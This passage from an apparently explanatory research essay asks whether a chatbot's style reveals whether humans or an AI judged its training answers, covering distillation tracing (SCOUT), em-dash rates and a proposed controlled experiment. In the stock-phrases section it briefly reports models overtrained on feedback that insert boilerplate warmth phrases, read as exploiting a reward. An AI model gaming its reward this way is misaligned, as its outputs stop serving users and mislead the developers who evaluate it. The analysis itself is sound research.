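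Those examples show how hard it would be to tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on human or simulated feedback. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model credits the German people in a single sentence. Both PPO models begin by crediting "various people" and then give a long, partly false history. The human-trained model describes Otto von Bismarck as a mayor, and the simulation-trained one writes that tribes called Tubal and Jabal arrived around 2300 BC. Asked about the number of known black holes, the human-trained model writes a paragraph and the simulation-trained one writes a single sentence, even though the simulation-trained model's answers are longer on average.

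As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two sources of feedback were more alike than they would normally be. The researchers designed the simulated raters to match people's tastes and their inconsistency. They also stopped working with a crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which removed some of the human disagreement with AI. A developer who wants to get good answers rather than to imitate crowdworkers would probably set up the AI raters differently.

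Human and AI feedback could differ in consistency. By Dubois and colleagues' measure, a person disagreed with the majority of other people about 35% of the time, while GPT-4 with a fixed prompt disagreed with its own majority verdict only about 10% of the time. This could affect a chatbot's style even if people and GPT-4 had the same tastes. Suppose a judge picks the answer with a list 55% of the time. Flipping a quarter of the verdicts at random reduces that to 52.5%. In the formula for ideal training, with β at 0.1, the original verdicts would raise the share of answers with lists from 20% to 65%, while the partly flipped verdicts would raise it only to 40%. AI feedback could therefore exaggerate a taste that people share, unless the developer adjusts the penalty to compensate.

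### Stock phrases and longer answers without a human comparison

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* reports that models trained for too long on AI feedback could become overly harsh. They could also include boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", in most answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

This phrase is rare enough that it could be strong evidence of AI feedback if models trained on human feedback never used it. It could also plausibly come from an AI judge, since, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels and helpfulness from human ones, and the phrase turned up in answers to harmful prompts. But there is no count of how often matched models used the phrase after human feedback on harmlessness.

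Overtraining also happens with human feedback. In *AlpacaFarm*, people liked models trained on human verdicts more at first and then less as training continued. The stray full stops that Lee and colleagues reported appeared with both kinds of feedback. I'd take a repeated stock phrase as a sign that a model has learned to exploit some reward, and its wording as a hint about the criteria. "Valued and cared for" suggests a reward for warmth, which either people or an AI could have supplied.

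Geng and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, though it also lacks a human comparison. They trained the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models. In one run, they always labeled the larger Qwen model's answer as better. In another, GPT-4o scored the same answers. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs, but the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on test prompts.

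The extra length probably comes from GPT-4o's well-known preference for long answers, as the researchers suggest. But the study compared an AI judge with a rule about model size. Human labels for the same pairs might also have made the answers 200 characters longer, in which case the extra length would not be evidence of AI feedback. *AlpacaFarm*'s crowdworkers preferred longer answers by nearly the same margin as its AI judges, so I wouldn't assume that human labels have no effect on length.

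### Data for a better test

The missing human comparison could use existing data. MultiPref has both human and AI labels for the same pairs of answers, and *AlpacaFarm* collected both for answers from one starting model. However, no published study seems to have trained matched chatbots on the two kinds of label in MultiPref and then compared how they write. Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels in one reward model, but they reported how well people liked the resulting model, before and after adjusting for length. Raters liked it about as much as a model trained on human labels alone.

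AI labels also depend on how researchers ask for them. He et al. had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already judged. On harmlessness, it agreed with the human labels on 79% of pairs when it scored each answer separately, but on only 56% when it chose between the two. Two models trained with the same AI judge could therefore differ in style, and a single AI-trained model can't represent AI feedback in general.

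"Human" labels can also come from different sources. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* derives its "human" labels from votes on stories, and warns that they aren't direct comparisons by human raters. A model trained on these labels, like one trained on the Reddit votes, may write differently from one trained on raters' direct comparisons.

No published study seems to have trained a classifier to tell models trained on human feedback from those trained on AI feedback either. A classifier might well distinguish one model of each kind, but that wouldn't show much, because two models trained on identical labels can also differ by chance. Researchers would need to train several models on each kind of label and test the classifier on models and judges it hadn't seen. Cost is not a serious obstacle for small models. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for their human training labels,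 and most of their training methods took less than two hours on one machine with eight processors.

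## Other causes of the same marks, and how a test could rule them out

Unlike researchers who train matched chatbots, an outsider studying a released chatbot doesn't know what went into it. At least six causes other than an AI judge can produce the headings, caveats or familiar turns of phrase that the outsider finds.

### Six other causes

Example answers in supervised fine-tuning can produce any of the marks. If the people who write the examples add a safety caveat to every medical answer, the model will add one too, before anyone has compared two of its answers. This cause is almost always present. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as standard practice and notes that most preference training can't begin until a model has a basic ability to follow instructions.

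Fine-tuning a chatbot on examples written by another model is called distillation. Its most typical effect is to make the chatbot sound like that model, but a judge that prefers its own style might have the same effect. A chatbot can also be trained with both a teacher and a judge. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral fine-tuned its small Ministral 3 models on text from its larger Mistral Medium 3, then had a reward model rank pairs of their answers for DPO. If a Ministral model sounds like Mistral Medium 3, the fine-tuning is enough to explain it, whether humans or an AI gave the verdicts used to train the reward model.

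A chatbot can learn to use headings, bold labels and lists from formatted training text, and a reader might mistake them for structure shaped by a rubric. Much of the web's technical writing is in Markdown, a simple code in which number signs mark headings and asterisks mark bold type. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays, which contained 28 headings, list items and similar features. Ten essays by the finished version contained five. So this model produced this formatting before anyone judged its answers, and its later training reduced it.

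Developers also reuse one model's outputs to train the next, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, and this spreads favoured words and stock phrases. The reuse can be accidental, because chatbot text ends up in the places where developers collect training data. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the rate of "rather than" in research papers about language processing rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words. A model pretrained on the 2026 papers could pick up the habit without any feedback.

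Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that this phrase is a side effect of training on pairwise preferences in general, rather than of using an AI judge in particular. Two of the four preference datasets they analysed contain human judgments.

A system prompt can also produce the same effects as feedback, including hedging. The best evidence comes from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 256,000 answers. For each answer, its developers put a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, into the system prompt. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the honesty instruction made models use "rather than" more often. Because the developers assigned the instruction at random, it must have caused the difference. UltraFeedback's definition of honesty includes expressing uncertainty, so the same instruction may well increase hedging. An outsider who can't see a chatbot's system prompt could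 mistake either effect for the result of a judge's preferences.

Finally, developers set style rules, which can add or remove almost any mark. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

### What em dashes reveal

Many readers treat the em dash as a sign of AI writing. Freeburg asked 12 models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first with no formatting instructions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown. In a separate run with four of the models, a third version of the request also banned em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

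| Model | No instruction | No Markdown | No Markdown and no em dashes (separate run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not tested |

GPT-4.1's rate of 9.10 was measured under an instruction that didn't mention em dashes. When explicitly told not to use them, it still did so at a rate of 3.86.

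With no instruction, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes at nearly the same rate. After the instruction about Markdown, GPT-4.1 used about 48 times as many as Opus. An outsider who compared the two through apps with different system prompts could therefore find a huge difference or almost none, even though neither model's training had changed.

Freeburg argues that the em dash is left over from Markdown and persists when a model is told to write prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. On this account, pretraining creates the tendency and RLHF strengthens or weakens it. The evidence that pretraining creates it is thin, since the pretrained Llama produced only four em dashes in 8,186 words. The finished version produced none, but the two versions differ in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't show which of them removed the dashes.

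Freeburg warns that the paper uses "RLHF" as shorthand, and that companies also differ in how they select data, fine-tune on examples, apply constitutional methods, divide text into tokens and set default system prompts. The rate of em dashes reflects all of these together. It might help identify a developer, but even that is uncertain, because the rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, from the same company, differ sevenfold. The rate gives no reason to favour either human or AI feedback as the source. People also vary widely, from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words in the eight published essays Freeburg measured.

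### Tracing a teacher

If a chatbot learned by imitating another model, its text can show which one. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on text from one of five larger models. They then tried to identify the larger model from each copy's text.

Of the obvious methods, comparing wording was barely better than guessing, and measuring predictability didn't work either. Summaries by its own student were especially hard for Google's Gemma model to predict. Measuring how predictable a chatbot's text is to each candidate judge may therefore fail to identify the real one.

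Grammar worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house collapsed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns, trained a simple classifier to recognise the five teachers by them, and then gave it the students' text. It named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time on seven datasets, where guessing would give 20%. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for some datasets.)

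Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, improved on this with a method called SCOUT. It counts patterns of three to five parts of speech and averages them over all of a candidate teacher's answers to make a profile. It then drops the 15% of patterns that differ least between candidates, since these can't help to tell them apart. Some candidates write in such an ordinary way that every model seems close to them, so SCOUT adjusts for that:

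score = (student's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those other distances

The candidate with the lowest score is the suspected teacher. If the two lowest scores are too close, SCOUT can decline to name one.

The patterns are often easy to see. Llama 3.3 70B starts its maths solutions with headings such as "Step 1", and Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes "let me". Llama 3 70B included the words "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers to one set of maths problems. A student model that copied those answers would seem to hedge, and a reader might attribute this to a judge that rewarded modesty when the student had only copied its teacher.

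Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Other groups had trained ten of the 12 further by rewards or self-play, without more text from R1. The other two had further training on R1's text. SCOUT identified R1 as the source for all 12 on each of four sets of questions, two about maths and two conversational. Wadhwa and colleagues' method identified R1 for nine of the 12 on the maths questions and for one on the conversational questions.

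R1 was the right answer in every case, so a method biased towards R1 would also have scored well. But SCOUT correctly classified the two models from before the distillation as not R1's students. In a separate experiment with 19 students of three other teachers, it identified the right teacher for 18 after maths training and 15 after conversational training. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never accepted a wrong one.

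### Why successful tracing weakens the inference

SCOUT's success is a problem for anyone trying to infer from a chatbot's style whether people or an AI judged its answers. The teacher's grammar appears in the student during supervised fine-tuning and persists through later training. In 13 public training histories, the student remained closer to its teacher at every later stage, including preference training and reinforcement learning, than it had been before distillation. A chatbot can therefore sound like another AI model because it imitated one, even if people judged all its answers.

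Even if a chatbot grows more like another model during reinforcement learning, that doesn't prove an AI judge was used. On one set of maths problems, seven of the 12 descendants resembled R1 more than their parent did, though at least five of those seven had received no additional text from R1. Their rewards probably strengthened habits they already had, as we would expect from the formula for ideal training. On the other set of maths problems, only three of the 12 became more like R1, so the effect isn't general. But a test that looks for growing resemblance to a suspected judge needs to account for how much resemblance grows without that judge.

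Failure to find a teacher is also weak evidence. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and fine-tuned them again on 800 answers from another. After about 200 of those answers, SCOUT identified the new teacher in all 36 cases. In a similar experiment, they completed the second round and removed the new teacher from the list of candidates. SCOUT then identified the original teacher in six of 18 cases, no better than guessing. A short round of fine-tuning before release could therefore hide the real teacher, and perhaps a judge's influence too.

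Models related to the teacher cause confusion even without more training. With ten candidate teachers, SCOUT picked R1 for all seven models in another group of R1's students. After the researchers added the students' six siblings to the candidates, SCOUT picked R1 for only one of the seven.

### Every change leaves a trace

The classifier in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* distinguished between ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) studied how small a difference between models a classifier can detect.

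The researchers' classifier was right 81% of the time when identifying which of eight models from different families wrote an answer, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed formatting and punctuation. It could also tell student models from their teachers, choosing correctly 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time in three pairs.

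The most relevant experiment used controlled fine-tuning. Modarres and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on maths problems with LoRA, whose added weights let them apply any fraction of the learned change:

new weights = original weights + α × learned change

The strength of the change, α, runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the full change). The researchers compared answers at seven strengths from 0.05 to 1. As α rose, the classifier distinguished the altered model from the original more accurately. It was much less accurate at separating neighbouring strengths, and for Llama the results mostly stayed near chance.

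This involved no preference training and no judge, so it shows that a change in a model's weights can leave a detectable trace in its text, whatever the purpose of the change. Modarres and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could be told apart even when they differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their data. Telling one human-judged model from one AI-judged model would therefore be weak evidence that the kind of judge caused the difference.

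### A test that could separate the causes

A convincing test needs many trained models, and those trained on human feedback must differ from each other about as much as those trained on AI feedback do. The design below would need no new methods.

Researchers start with six open models from different families and fine-tune each on the same human-written examples. Each model then writes its own pair of answers to each of 10,000 prompts, because pairs written by other models would give it new text to imitate. Four AI judges from different companies and four groups of people judge the same pairs under the same written instructions. The groups might be paid raters from two regions, university students and subject experts.

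The researchers train three copies of each starting model on each set of verdicts, with different random seeds, for a total of 6 × 8 × 3 = 144 trained models. They keep the training method and drift penalty the same and compare the models after equal amounts of drift. Otherwise, a judge whose verdicts moved a model further would seem to have different tastes. Dubois and colleagues paid roughly $3,000 for their human training labels. At that price per set, the 24 sets of human verdicts would cost about $72,000.

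The researchers train two further groups of models to check for the most likely false alarms. The first group learns from AI verdicts with enough random errors added to match people's inconsistency, which tests whether consistency alone explains a difference. In the second group, called the distilled arm, the starting model first imitates text from one of the AI judges and then learns from verdicts, which come from people for half the models and from AI judges for the rest. These models need their own answer pairs because the imitation changes how they write.

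The researchers choose marks in advance, such as headings, caveats, claims of compliance and resemblance to each judge's text, and measure them in several hundred answers from each trained model. The questions should allow answers to vary in style. In one of Modarres and colleagues' tests, the classifier identified the author 95% of the time for arguments and advice, but only 36% of the time for rewritten text.

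A classifier then learns to sort the models into human-judged and AI-judged. In each round, the researchers leave one starting model, one AI judge and one rater group out of training, then test the classifier only on models that combine those parts. Each round uses 90 models for training and six for testing, and there are 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 possible rounds.

The number of judges matters more than the number of answers. If a mark has nothing to do with whether a judge is human, the four AI judges would still all come out above the four rater groups on it, or all below, 2 times in 70 by chance, or about 3% of the time. With two AI judges and two rater groups, this would happen a third of the time. If the researchers tried 40 such marks in the full design, they should expect about one to separate the groups perfectly by chance, so they have to choose the marks beforehand and test them on unseen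 judges.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The classifier fails even with judges and rater groups it has seen | Human and AI feedback leave much the same style, or the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs |
| It succeeds only with judges and groups it has seen | Particular judges leave marks, but AI judges have no shared mark |
| It succeeds with new judges and groups, but not with new starting models | The marks depend on how the model wrote before, so an outsider would need the earlier version |
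| It succeeds until the AI verdicts have as many random errors as people's | AI judges' consistency caused the difference, and their tastes didn't |
| It succeeds with everything new, but labels distilled, human-judged models as AI-judged | It detects an AI-like style and works only where imitation is unlikely |
| It succeeds with everything new and sorts the distilled models correctly | Style can reveal the kind of judge, at least for models of this size with this training |

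The distilled arm, in which the models had an AI teacher, would probably determine how useful the result is in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier flags 80% of AI-judged models and 10% of human-judged ones when neither group had an AI teacher. The likelihood ratio is then 8. If the classifier flags 90% and 75% when both groups had one, the ratio is 1.2. The second ratio is usually the relevant one for a commercial chatbot.

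Even the best result in the table would leave two gaps. Commercial developers mix human and AI verdicts, so the researchers would also need to test models trained on known mixtures. They would need to fine-tune some models again after training them on the verdicts, because about 200 answers were enough to redirect SCOUT to a new teacher.

### What an outsider can do now

An outsider who has only the chatbot's text should collect it through a developer interface if possible, to avoid the app's system prompt. They should also repeat the questions with different formatting instructions. A mark that disappears after one sentence of instruction, like Opus 4.6's em dashes, is weak evidence of how the model was trained. Open-ended questions are best, and a small sample can be enough. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 descendants with 100 maths questions or 50 conversational ones.

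The outsider can then compare the chatbot's text with text from models it may have been trained to imitate. If there is a clear match, imitation can explain an AI-like style, so the style is little evidence of whether humans or an AI gave the feedback. If there is no match, the chatbot may still have imitated a model the outsider didn't test, or later training may have hidden the resemblance.

Better analysis can't fully solve this. Jang and colleagues prove a limit for anyone who sees only outputs and has to choose between two equally likely training histories:

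best possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Here d measures how much the whole collection of answers differs between the two training histories, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. At d = 0.2, no method can be right more than 60% of the time. Collecting more answers can raise d, but not if the two histories produced chatbots that write identically.

Earlier versions of the model help much more. If a mark was already as common before preference training as after it, the verdicts didn't add it, and an outsider shouldn't count it as evidence of an AI judge. If it became more common, preference training is a likely cause, but either kind of judge could have given the verdicts. The versions must come from immediately before and after preference training, and Freeburg's pretrained and finished Llama models are separated by more than that stage.

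An earlier version of a model can also help to identify its teacher. DistillDetect, an older method that Jang and colleagues tested for comparison, measures which candidate's text has become more probable than it was before the distillation. When the students' siblings were among the candidates, it still picked R1 for six of the seven students, while SCOUT picked it for one. But DistillDetect needs a version from before the distillation. With one from afterwards, it found R1 for only three of the 12 descendants on the maths questions. Even with the right version, it did badly on conversational questions, finding R1 for none of the descendants on one set and four on the other.

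With access to the weights, a tester can analyze an answer sentence by sentence. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated how probable each sentence of a distilled model's answer was under the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled model. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. They called a sentence "boosted" if the teacher and the original student roughly agreed but the distilled model gave it a different probability, usually a higher one. These two kinds made up over 70% of sentences on average in the three open models they studied.

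A chatbot's sentences could help show whether it was trained to imitate another model or trained on an AI judge's verdicts. A judge that only gives verdicts supplies no sentences to copy, so its influence should appear mainly as more frequent use of habits the chatbot already had. Many sentences typical of another model would suggest imitation. But training on another model's outputs (distillation) has also made existing habits more frequent, so an increase in those habits isn't enough to identify an AI judge.

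If a chatbot's training data is published, an outsider may not need to study its style to learn who gave the feedback. According to the datasets' documentation, GPT-4o judged the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and people judged those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. To test whether those verdicts caused a particular mark, an outsider can count how often it appears in winning and losing answers of similar length, then check whether it became more common after training on that data.

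Zamaraeva and colleagues report that raters in preference data favour the phrase "rather than". Yet when they had three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B write research papers, the final model used the phrase no more often than the version from before preference training. The judge in this model's preference training is known to be an AI, so this is a case of AI feedback without the supposed mark of preference training.
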